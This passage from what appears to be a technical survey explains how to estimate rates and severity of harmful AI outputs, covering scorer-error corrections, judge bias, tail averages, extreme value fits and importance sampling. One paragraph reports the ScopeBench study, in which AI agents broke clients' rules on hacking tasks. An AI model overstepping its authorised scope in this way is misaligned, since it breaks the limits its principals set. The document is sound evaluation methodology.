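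For this reason, Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected rate by default. They apply the correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. The scorer in the first example is far past the one-tenth threshold, since false positives make up more than half of its flags.

In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) measured how often 17 language models agree with authoritarian statements. They used three other models as judges and corrected the rates in this way. To calculate the intervals, they resampled both the responses and the human-labelled data used to estimate the judges' error rates. For the model EuroLLM 9B, the corrected rate in open-ended answers was 52.1 percent, with an interval from 33 to 100 percent. Treating the judges' error rates as known would have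 made the interval misleadingly narrow.

### Error rates that differ

Measuring a scorer's error rates separately for every model doubles or triples the labelling work, but reusing one set of rates can make a comparison between models worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on questions with known answers. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge, Mistral Large, rated Gemma 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3 that excluded the true difference.

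Fiedler traces the failure to the correction's denominator, $Se+Sp-1$, which statisticians call Youden's index. This index is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small index magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

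When harm is rare, a scorer with a high Youden's index can still create a false difference between two versions of a model. Suppose both versions have a true rate of 0.1 percent, but the scorer's false-positive rate is 0.1 percent for the old version and 0.2 percent for the new one, perhaps because the new version explains its refusals in more detail. Youden's index is about 0.90 for both. If the evaluator corrects both measured rates using the old version's error rates, the estimate for the new version is 0.21 percent, about twice its true rate.

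Error rates can also vary with the prompt. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and measured how often they made up facts under different kinds of follow-up prompt. The automatic scorer had a high overall F1 score (0.916) in a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false-positive rate was 2.6 percent under one kind of prompt and 33.3 percent under another. Each rate came from a few dozen responses at most, and the variation across all six kinds of prompt could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

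A direct check on the comparison was more conclusive. Crayton took 300 model-question pairs and compared a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge with one that neutrally asked it to reconsider. The scorer measured a 9.3-point increase in the rate of made-up facts under the confident prompt. A second language model, used as the reference, measured an increase of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The 7.0-point difference between the two estimates had an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. No person labelled these responses, so the study shows that the comparison depends on the scorer but can't show which scorer was right.

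Crayton also writes out where such errors come from. For each prompt condition, the scorer's net bias is

$$b=(1-Sp)(1-\pi)-(1-Se)\,\pi,$$

the wrong flags minus the missed cases. The measured difference between two conditions is off by the difference between their biases. A pooled accuracy figure doesn't reveal this, because errors that cancel in the pool may all fall on one side of the comparison.

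### A scorer that flags nothing

If the scorer flags no outputs ($m=0$), the numerator of the correction is $Sp-1$, so the corrected estimate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders and an automatic gate that passes or fails each of its conversations. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring kinds of fault, and the gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 longer conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as orders that went wrong at the confirmation step, but the gate had passed every conversation. By the rule of three, its sensitivity could have been at most about 13 percent.

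The language model that judged the conversations had flagged many of these problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in confirming orders or keeping track of the cart. Its scoring form had no category for these faults, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so a better judge alone would not have changed the gate's results.

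Zhang and colleagues also illustrate the correction for a gate that flags some conversations. If the gate fails 10 percent of conversations and catches about a fifth of the faults, the true rate would be 29 to 56 percent, depending on the gate's specificity. The range is only a rough guide because they never measured specificity, and their sensitivity figure is for kinds of fault, not single conversations. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing the scorer on outputs known to be harmful before trusting a count of zero.

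### When a comparison survives

Two models can have badly wrong measured rates and still be in the right order. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

$$m_2-m_1=(Se+Sp-1)(\pi_2-\pi_1).$$

If a scorer has the same sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ on two systems, the false positives cancel when we subtract one measured rate of harmful outputs from the other. On average, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by $Se+Sp-1$. An imperfect scorer that is better than chance therefore makes the difference too small but keeps its sign.

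The ratio of the rates needs a stronger condition. If false positives are negligible, each measured rate is about $Se\,\pi$, and the sensitivity cancels:

$$\frac{m_2}{m_1}\approx\frac{Se\,\pi_2}{Se\,\pi_1}=\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}.$$

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They measured how often nine models describe politically sensitive images in terms that favour the Chinese government's account. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found 44 percent of the cases that a majority of human experts identified, and 86 percent of its flags were correct. They therefore treat the overall rate of 10.9 percent as a lower bound but trust the ratios between conditions.

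False positives are negligible only if they are few compared with the lower of the two rates. Yang and colleagues' figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged 3 of the 159 sampled responses that the experts considered free of such framing, or 1.9 percent. That is small compared with the 18.7 percent measured for Chinese models with Chinese prompts, but false positives alone could account for the entire 1.6 percent measured for non-Chinese models with English prompts. For harm at 0.1 percent, even a specificity of 99.9 percent is too low. If the true rates are 0.1 and 0.2 percent and the sensitivity is 0.5, the measured ratio is 1.3 instead of 2. With a specificity of 99.99 percent, it is 1.8.

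A scorer's sensitivity can also differ between the groups being compared. In the human-labelled sample, Claude missed all six of the cases from non-Chinese models but only 17 of the 35 from Chinese models. Claude, the human majority and a second judge, GPT-5.5, all found a higher rate for Chinese models, but Claude put it at 3.2 times the rate for the others, while the human majority and GPT-5.5 put it at 1.6 times.

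### Checking outputs by hand

The most reliable way to remove false positives is to have people review every flagged output. This takes little work when harm is rare. In the first example, reviewers would read 190 of the 100,000 outputs and confirm 90. Having people read all 100,000 is rarely an option, since Dobi and colleagues estimate that labelling with a language model costs about 5 percent as much as human labelling.

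Finding the ten harmful outputs that the scorer missed is much harder, because they are among 99,810 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs will contain none of the ten about 90 percent of the time. Reviewers who find no harmful outputs in that sample can conclude only that fewer than 0.3 percent of unflagged outputs are harmful, a limit three times the true rate for all outputs. To lower the limit to 0.01 percent, they would have to review 30,000 outputs and find none harmful. Random sampling can therefore identify a scorer that misses many harmful outputs, but it can't precisely measure how many a good scorer misses.

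Testing the scorer on harmful outputs from another source takes fewer labels. With 200 such outputs and a sensitivity near 0.9, the sensitivity estimate is accurate to within about four percentage points. Dividing the 90 confirmed outputs by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 100 harmful outputs. This method requires test outputs that are as hard to recognise as the ones being counted, because obvious examples would make the sensitivity look too high.

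Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) combined human review with the correction in *ScopeBench*. They gave eight AI agents hacking tasks that the agents could complete only by breaking the client's rules. An agent that produced the secret code proving success had therefore broken the rules. A language model judged the other runs, and an expert checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the flagged runs and found no violations among the unflagged ones. After weighting these results to match the full set of runs, the researchers estimated the judge's sensitivity at 100 percent and its specificity at 90.5 percent. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.8's violation rate from 30.0 to 22.6 percent.

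The 50 unflagged runs contained no violations, but up to about 6 percent of all 882 unflagged runs could still contain one. The judge may therefore have missed about 50 violations, and its sensitivity could be as low as 82 percent.

Their study also shows why error rates must be measured on the outputs being counted. On an earlier set of 100 runs, the same judge's specificity was only 65.4 percent. Applying that figure to the new runs would have given a negative rate of hidden violations for six of the eight agents.

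### A second scorer, or a combined estimate

An alternative that takes less work is to pass the flagged outputs to a stricter scorer and count only the ones it also flags. Suppose the second scorer also has a sensitivity of 0.9 and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the first scorer's false positives. The combined sensitivity falls to 0.81 and the false-positive rate drops to 0.005 percent. The measured rate is then 0.086 percent, which is 14 percent too low instead of 90 percent too high, and the second scorer has to score only 190 outputs.

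This calculation assumes that the scorers make different mistakes. If the second scorer confirms half of the first one's false positives, the measured rate is still 31 percent too high. In Luo and colleagues' study, the more lenient of two judges flagged every response that the stricter one did, so requiring both to agree would have been the same as using the stricter one alone. Einwiller and colleagues try to reduce shared bias by requiring agreement among judges from the United States, China and the Middle East. Dobi and colleagues compared a majority vote of three language models with a single human reviewer. For one policy, the vote lowered the false-positive rate by 2.7 points but also lowered sensitivity by 5.0 points. For another, it made almost no difference to either.

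An evaluator can also combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. The method that Fiedler found most reliable, PPI++, uses the estimate

$$\hat\pi=\bar Y+\lambda\,(m_{\text{all}}-m_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the rate of harm that people found in the labelled sample, $m_{\text{labelled}}$ is the judge's rate in the same sample, and $m_{\text{all}}$ is its rate in the large set. If the labelled sample happens to contain too few flagged outputs, the second term adjusts the estimate upwards. The weight $\lambda$ increases with the judge's agreement with people. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate stays close to $\bar Y$, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction would divide by a number near zero.

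The method needs human labels for every model in a comparison. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly favored Gemma but estimated its advantage at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. It also saves less labelling when harm is rare. With a true rate of 0.1 percent and the scorer from the first example, the judge's labels reduce the variance by at most 43 percent, so 10,000 human labels give at most the precision of about 17,000 without the judge. Those 10,000 labelled outputs would still include only about ten harmful ones.

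### Human labellers and rare cases

All these remedies treat human labels as correct, but people also miss a larger share of cases when cases are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 percent of them on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate. Voting helps only when the typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and here most voters tended to make the same mistake.

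Their field experiment, with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, separated the true frequency of cases from the frequency that labellers learned to expect. In every group, 20 percent of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. A third of the images each person saw were test images, and the platform revealed the right answer after each one. Cancerous cells appeared in 20 percent of the test images for some groups and 50 percent for others. The groups that saw 20 percent missed more of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images, while the groups that saw 50 percent missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Since the unlabelled images were equally difficult for everyone, the feedback must have changed how readily people labelled an image as cancerous.

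Asking for probabilities also helped. With rare-positive feedback, the pooled yes/no answers of nine people missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities instead, the researchers used the test images to recalibrate each person's answers and then the pooled ones. The miss rate fell to about 9 percent, with false alarms of about 3 percent. The gain came from recalibrating the pooled probabilities, which were systematically too low. Recalibrating each person's answers on its own raised individuals' miss rate from 35–40 percent to about 60 percent.

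These cases were at least a hundred times as common as harm at 0.1 percent, and nobody in these experiments labelled AI outputs. If the same effect applies, it will be weakest for reviewers of flagged outputs, about half of which are harmful, and strongest for reviewers of a random sample of unflagged outputs, almost none of which are. The random sample is meant to reveal the scorer's misses, so reviewers who also miss them would make the scorer look better than it is. Mixing flagged and unflagged outputs in one queue without marking which is which, as Caldwell and colleagues did, keeps harmful outputs common enough for reviewers to expect them. Adding known harmful examples with feedback has a similar effect, but gives reviewers more to read.

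Careful reviewers also miss different defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read the same 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, and both flagged 8 of the same ones. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those the defect was real and one reviewer had missed it.

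## Measuring how bad the worst outputs are

Even when every verdict is correct, a count gives an output just over the threshold the same weight as the worst possible one, so a vague hint can count as much as a complete set of instructions. Several other measures account for severity, but most need more data.

### Two lists with the same count

Two hypothetical models each produce 100 outputs, scored for harm from 0 to 100. For each model, 95 outputs score 20. Model A's other five score 76, 77, 78, 79 and 80, while model B's score 76, 82, 90, 97 and 100.

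| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 22.9 | 23.5 |
| Exceedance rate at 75 | 5% | 5% |
| 97th percentile (the score that 3% of outputs reach) | 78 | 90 |
| Tail average of the worst 5% | 78 | 89 |
| Expected maximum of 10 samples | 43.3 | 48.1 |
| Expected maximum of 100 samples | 79.1 | 97.2 |
| Expected excess over 75 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

A *high quantile*, such as the 97th percentile, doesn't change if the outputs above it get worse. Model B's 97th percentile would still be 90 if its two highest scores were 91 and 92.

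The *tail average* is the mean score of the worst x percent of outputs, so every score in that group affects it. In finance it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or tail value at risk (TVaR). The tail average depends on the choice of x. When x is 10, the group from each list includes five harmless outputs, which lower the tail averages to 49 and 54.5.

The *expected maximum* over $k$ samples is the average highest score in $k$ random draws. It applies when someone asks $k$ times and keeps the most harmful answer. If a share $F(s)$ of outputs scores at most $s$, then all $k$ draws score at most $s$ with probability $F(s)^k$. The figures for ten samples are so low because ten draws miss all five harmful outputs 60 percent of the time.

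The *expected excess* is the average amount by which outputs exceed the threshold, counting outputs below it as zero. It equals the exceedance rate times the mean excess among outputs above the threshold, which gives 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 for A and 0.05 × 14 = 0.70 for B. An evaluator should report both factors, because a model with only one output in 100 above the threshold, scoring 90, would also have an expected excess of 0.15.

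The tail average and the expected excess are closely related. If $q$ is the score that a share $\alpha$ of outputs reaches, then

$$\text{tail average}=q+\frac{\text{expected excess over }q}{\alpha}.$$

For model A and the worst 5 percent, $q$ is 76 and the expected excess over $q$ is 0.10, which gives 76 + 0.10/0.05 = 78.

All these measures except the quantile do arithmetic on the scores, so they assume that equal steps on the scale are equally serious. That may not be true of a judge's ratings, and stretching the top of the scale can change which model looks worse. For example, if one model's two worst outputs both score 0.80 and another's score 0.60 and 0.98, the first model looks worse, with an average of 0.80 against 0.79. But if the evaluator replaces each score $s$ with $-\log(1-s)$, the averages become 1.61 and 2.41, and the second model looks worse.

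### Ranking models by tail averages

The case for ranking language models by tail averages goes back to *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023), which took two definitions from economics. One model is safer than another to the first order if no quantile of its harm scores is higher, and safer to the second order if no tail average of its harm scores is higher, whatever share the average covers. The first condition implies the second, and the second implies that the ordinary average is no higher, because the ordinary average is the tail average of the worst 100 percent. Anyone who prefers less harm and is averse to risk should choose the model that is safer to the second order.

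The second condition is useful because quantile curves often cross, with one model better at the 90th percentile and the other at the 99th. Nitsure and colleagues scored 12 models' responses to 5,000 instructions with eight automatic quality metrics and merged these into one score per response. They found a clear ranking of the models when they compared tail averages, but not when they compared quantiles.

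Flan-T5 ranked sixth of the 12 models by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others, but close to last by tail averages. A win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses. Flan-T5 also ranked close to last by quantiles, so this result is evidence against win rates but doesn't favor tail averages over quantiles.

Nitsure and colleagues also compared the toxicity of five models, using about 20,000 prompts and ten completions of each. Over all prompts, the quantile and tail-average rankings were identical. The choice of text to score affected the rankings more, with Falcon 40B coming fourth when only the completions were scored but second when the prompts were included.

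Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, made the tail average their main measure of social harm. They gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and collected one response to each. Three language models judged every response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The researchers turned these judgments into four scores $h_i$ between 0 and 1, and combined them into a log-risk:

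$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i).$$

The tail average covers the worst 5 percent of prompts for each model, or about 45 prompts. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Mean log-risk | Tail average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) |
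| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) |

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their results contain no such pair. Among models whose means are within 25 percent of each other, the tail averages differ by at most 13 percent. The mean and the tail average rank all 11 models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places, and the intervals for those two overlap. The paper's example of a "decision flip" is gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, which come seventh and eighth on both measures. The interval for the difference between their tail averages includes zero.

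The tail averages were still precise enough to separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models at the 95 percent level, and the ranking hardly changed when the researchers left out any one judge. A test on the full set of log-risks separated 48 pairs, even though it was corrected for multiple comparisons and the tail-average test was not. On these prompts, the tail average therefore measured how bad the worst responses were but added almost no information about which model was safer.

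The logarithm also gives a few prompts a lot of weight. If all three judges give a response the maximum score for bias, bias alone adds 13.8 to its log-risk. The value stops at 13.8 because the researchers add 0.000001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. One such prompt among 45 adds 0.3 to the tail average, about as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those two models keep the same order without the logarithm.

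### Severity measures in training

Entesari and Fazlyab report seven quantiles of the harm probability, from the 10th percentile to the 99th, along with the share of responses above 0.4. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-9B on three tasks, with harmful examples making up half the training data, and used their method to preserve the model's safety. The share above 0.4 stayed within about one percentage point of its initial 54.6 percent, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.781 to between 0.822 and 0.857, so the worst responses may have become more harmful. The rise is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs, but it occurred on all three tasks.

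Higher quantiles were less informative. On one task with the smaller Qwen-3.5-4B, the 90th percentile ranged from 0.707 to 0.962 across the original model and all the training methods, while the 99th percentile ranged only from 0.938 to 1. With 700 prompts, it also depends on only about seven responses.

Their training method uses an expected excess. With their main settings, the original limit allows the log-probability of the safe answer to fall by more than 0.1 on at most 5 percent of safety examples. This limit is based on a count, which changes in jumps and so gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. They replace it with a stricter condition that changes smoothly enough to provide one. The average fall, counting any rise as zero, must be no more than 0.005. This guarantees the original limit, because the average would be above 0.005 if more than 5 percent of examples fell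 by more than 0.1.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train directly on the tail average. They maximise the average reward of the worst share of responses, and let the user choose that share after training. They average over the worst responses to each prompt and then across prompts, whereas SHARP uses one response per prompt and averages over the worst prompts.

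The two versions can give very different results. Of the earlier models, X responds harmfully to any given prompt 1 percent of the time, and Y always responds harmfully to one prompt in 100. If harmful responses score 1 and the rest score 0, the worst 1 percent of all responses averages 1 for both models. Averaging the worst 1 percent for each prompt, then averaging across prompts, gives 1 for X but 0.01 for Y.

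### Fitting a curve to the tail

The worst 0.1 percent of 2,000 outputs is two outputs, too few for a reliable tail average. The *peaks over threshold* method uses less extreme outputs to estimate what the extreme ones look like. The evaluator chooses a fairly high threshold $u$, fits a curve to the amounts by which scores exceed it, and extends the curve beyond the data. A lower threshold gives more data, but the curve may fit the added scores less well.

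The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. Under broad conditions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow it, whatever the distribution of the scores as a whole. The probability that an exceedance is more than $y$ above the threshold is

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

or $e^{-y/\sigma}$ when $\xi=0$. The *scale* $\sigma$ says how far exceedances typically go beyond the threshold. The *tail index* $\xi$ says how slowly the probability of ever higher scores falls off. With a scale of 1, an exceedance is more than 5 above the threshold 0.7 percent of the time if the tail index is 0, but 8.2 percent of the time if it is 0.5. If it is −0.1, the probability is only 0.1 percent, and no score can be more than 10 above the threshold.

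The tail index also determines how the expected maximum grows with the number of samples, $k$. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reviews the theorem behind this. If the highest of many independent scores, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution, that distribution must be one of three types, which correspond to a positive, zero or negative tail index. For large $k$, each doubling of $k$ adds about $0.69\sigma$ to the expected maximum if the index is 0, and multiplies it by about 1.4 if the index is 0.5. If the index is negative, the maximum approaches a ceiling as $k$ grows.

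Once an evaluator has fitted the curve, the tail average of a much smaller share follows from a formula that Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use for financial losses. If $r$ is the share of outputs above $u$ divided by the smaller share, the tail average is

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{r^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right],$$

or $u+\sigma(1+\log r)$ when $\xi=0$. The tail index must be below 1, because otherwise the average is infinite.

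Suppose 100 of 2,000 outputs exceed the threshold $u$, the scale is 1, and the evaluator wants the average of the worst 0.1 percent, so that $r=50$. With a tail index of 0, that average is 4.9 above the threshold. But with 100 exceedances, the estimated index has a standard error of about 0.1, so −0.2 and 0.2 are both within two standard errors of 0. If the scale stays at 1, those values give averages 3.1 and 8.7 above the threshold. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because a fit with a higher index usually has a lower scale.

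Pérez Mendoza and Godin found that extrapolation can help when data are plentiful. They trained two neural networks to hedge a stock option in simulated markets, one on the plain average of the worst 0.1 percent of losses and the other on an estimate of that average extrapolated from a fitted tail. The networks had the same mean error in ordinary markets, but in the most extreme 0.1 percent of markets, the one trained on the fitted tail had a mean error of 10.0, versus 17.5 for the other. The advantage remained when they reduced the training data from 400,000 price paths to 50,000, which is still far more than the number of outputs in most safety tests.

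### Testing the tail index

Two models with the same average and the same tail average could still have different tail indices, and one would then produce worse outputs at the far extreme. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether evaluators can measure this difference. Four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) each completed 30,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard toxicity dataset. The Detoxify classifier gave every completion a toxicity probability between 0 and 1.

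Before these runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass:

1. The 95 percent interval for the difference between their averages lies within ±0.10.
2. The interval for the difference between their tail averages, over the worst 10 percent, lies within ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalised Pareto distribution for either model.
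5. Neither model's tail index changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves up or down by two percentile points.

A pair that passed all five would count as different if the tail indices differed by more than 0.10 and their 95 percent intervals did not overlap. No pair met all these conditions, but three results initially looked like discoveries.

In a pilot with only 2,000 prompts, Zhou ran Qwen with and without random noise added to its inputs. The tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. But the pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, so the difference of 0.28 was about one standard error. The intervals for the two estimates also overlapped widely, which was a warning that the difference might not be real. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

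The number of exceedances needed from each model, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ in a two-sided 5 percent test, is at least

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With a tail index near 0 and a difference of 0.10, this comes to about 1,570 exceedances. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, that takes 31,400 prompts per model, slightly more than Zhou used. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 125,600 prompts per model. The required number of exceedances also grows with the index. At an index of 0.9, close to the values in the pilot, detecting a difference of 0.10 would take more than 5,600 exceedances.

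The tail indices at the 95th-percentile threshold were also misleading. They ranged from 0.91 to 1.21 across the four models, which suggests extremely heavy tails, but scores that cannot exceed 1 cannot have such tails. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) explains that a quantity with a finite upper limit should have a negative index, but standard estimation methods often produce estimates that violate this. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits. At the 99th percentile, Mistral-Nemo's index was −1.01, because many of its scores were clustered just below 1.

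Zhou then converted each score $s$ to the logit scale, $\log(s/(1-s))$, which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, the indices were between −0.18 and 0, and all four fits passed. The conversion removed the heavy tails without changing the order of the outputs.

Converting the scores cannot recover severity that the scorer didn't measure. Detoxify gave scores between 0.995 and 0.998 to three Mistral-Nemo completions that differ greatly in how disturbing they are: a fictional murder threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument on a bus or similar vehicle. A tail average of such scores would mostly reflect how often the classifier had high confidence.

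The last apparent difference that did not hold up came when Zhou compared every pair of models at five thresholds on the logit scale. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had non-overlapping intervals, with a difference of 0.139, but only at the 97th percentile. The pair failed the stability check because Qwen's index changed too much when the threshold moved. An evaluator who had tried only the 97th percentile would have reported a difference.

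Zhou used the 99th percentile for the final comparison because the curve fitted all four models there. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had similar enough averages and tail averages to be compared. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped. Zhou concludes that the tail index did not distinguish these models any further than the average and tail average did.

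I think the result reflects how hard the index is to measure more than whether it differs between models. The 99th percentile leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's third check requires. By the formula above, that is enough to detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. Zhou's full rule is strict even with 1,500 exceedances. In simulations with known tail indices, it detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46 percent of the time, though it detected a difference of 0.15 in 90 percent of cases.

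The study also covers only one dataset and one comparable pair of models, and Zhou chose the logit scale and the final threshold after seeing the data. A second scorer, which measured how improbable each completion was under a language model, did not help, because the generalised Pareto distribution fitted none of its results and the highest scores went to oddities such as stray computer code. Zhou has not yet shown that the checks can confirm a real difference on language-model data.

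### What typical samples support

The number of outputs in the tail limits how precisely any severity measure can be estimated. Suppose the tail index is 0, the outputs are independent, and $m$ of them lie in the tail. The standard error is then about $\sigma/\sqrt m$ for the quantile where the tail begins, $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$ for the tail average, and $1/\sqrt m$ for the tail index. If the tail is the worst 5 percent of 1,000 outputs, $m$ is 50 and the three standard errors are about $0.14\sigma$, $0.20\sigma$ and 0.14.

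An error of $0.20\sigma$ is acceptable for a tail average, since outputs above the threshold exceed it by $\sigma$ on average. An error of 0.14 makes the tail index nearly useless, because the indices of Zhou's four models differed by at most 0.18 on the logit scale. A few thousand outputs are therefore enough to estimate a 95th percentile or the average of the worst 5 percent, but not to compare tail indices.

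The expected excess over a fixed threshold is also practical, but for the same kind of tail it takes twice as many outputs as the count to reach the same precision. Its relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/m}$, compared with $1/\sqrt m$ for the count. With 25 exceedances, the error is 28 percent for the expected excess and 20 percent for the count. The expected maximum is reliable only if $k$ is much smaller than the number of outputs. When $k$ equals the number of outputs, as in the example with 100 samples, the highest score gets 63 percent of the weight.

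These figures get worse if the tail is heavy. With a tail index of 0.5 or more, the variance of the excesses is infinite, and one extreme output can dominate the tail average no matter how large the sample is. Scores with an upper limit avoid this, but they don't help if most of the worst outputs score close to the limit. An evaluator should look at the highest scores before choosing a measure.

When harm is very rare, no summary of severity works. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, the worst 5 percent of 1,000 outputs contains about one harmful output and 49 harmless ones, so the tail average mostly describes ordinary behaviour. With so few exceedances, the evaluator can list their scores and read the outputs instead.

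## Estimating rates too low to count

Plain counting needs 100 million outputs to measure a rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10 percent. Several newer methods need far fewer. They sample where harmful outputs are common, or move towards such outputs in stages, and then calculate the rate for the model as it normally runs. The methods differ mainly in the access they require and in how they fail.

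### Importance sampling

Suppose an evaluator has a variant of the tested model that produces harmful responses much more often. For a fixed prompt, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the tested model gives response $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the variant gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The harm probability is

$$\mu=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

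The second sum only multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, but it is an average over the variant's responses. The evaluator can therefore draw $n$ responses from the variant and calculate

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,h(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The ratio $w$ is the *importance weight*. A harmful response that the variant gives 400 times as often as the tested model counts as 1/400 of an event. As long as the variant can give every harmful response that the tested model can, each term in the sum has an expected value of $\mu$, so the estimate is unbiased at any sample size.

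In this invented example, a prompt has only three possible responses, and the evaluator can choose between two variants.

| Response | Tested model | Variant 1 | Weight for variant 1 | Variant 2 | Weight for variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.89% | 50% | not used | 50% | not used |
| Harmful list of steps | 0.10% | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.01% | 10 |
| Harmful story | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001 | 49.99% | 0.0002 |

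The true harm probability is 0.11 percent. If 100 responses from variant 1 include 41 lists and 9 stories, the estimate is

$$\frac{41\times0.0025+9\times0.001}{100}=0.0011,$$

which is right to two digits. A hundred responses from the tested model would contain no harmful response nine times out of ten.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Let $r$ be the share of the variant's responses that are harmful, and let $c$ be the standard deviation of the weights among harmful responses, divided by their mean. Then

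$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac1n\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{c^2}{r}\right].$$

The first part is large if the variant rarely produces harm, and the second is large if the weights are uneven. For variant 1, $r$ is 0.5 and $c^2$ is 0.07, so 100 responses give a relative standard error of 11 percent. Plain counting would need about 79,000 responses to reach the same relative standard error.

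The ideal variant would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the tested model gives them. Every weight would then equal $\mu$, so a single response would be enough to find $\mu$ exactly. Nobody can construct this variant without already knowing $\mu$, but the formula shows that a variant has to produce harmful responses both often and in the right proportions.

### A confident underestimate

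Variant 2 is harmful as often as variant 1, but it nearly always writes stories, while the tested model mostly writes lists. In 99 percent of samples of 100, variant 2 produces no lists. A typical sample has 50 harmful stories, which gives an estimate of $50\times0.0002/100$, or 0.01 percent. That is an eleventh of the true rate, yet the 95 percent interval runs only from about 0.008 to 0.012 percent. The remaining 1 percent of samples include a list, whose weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 10 percent. The average over all samples still equals the true rate of 0.11 percent, but an evaluator who runs the method once will almost certainly get an underestimate that looks precise.

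The usual warning sign is a few very large weights, but a sample made up of stories doesn't show it because every story has the same weight. Yang and colleagues explain that the variant rarely gives the responses with the largest weights, so a sample is least informative about uneven weights when they are most uneven.

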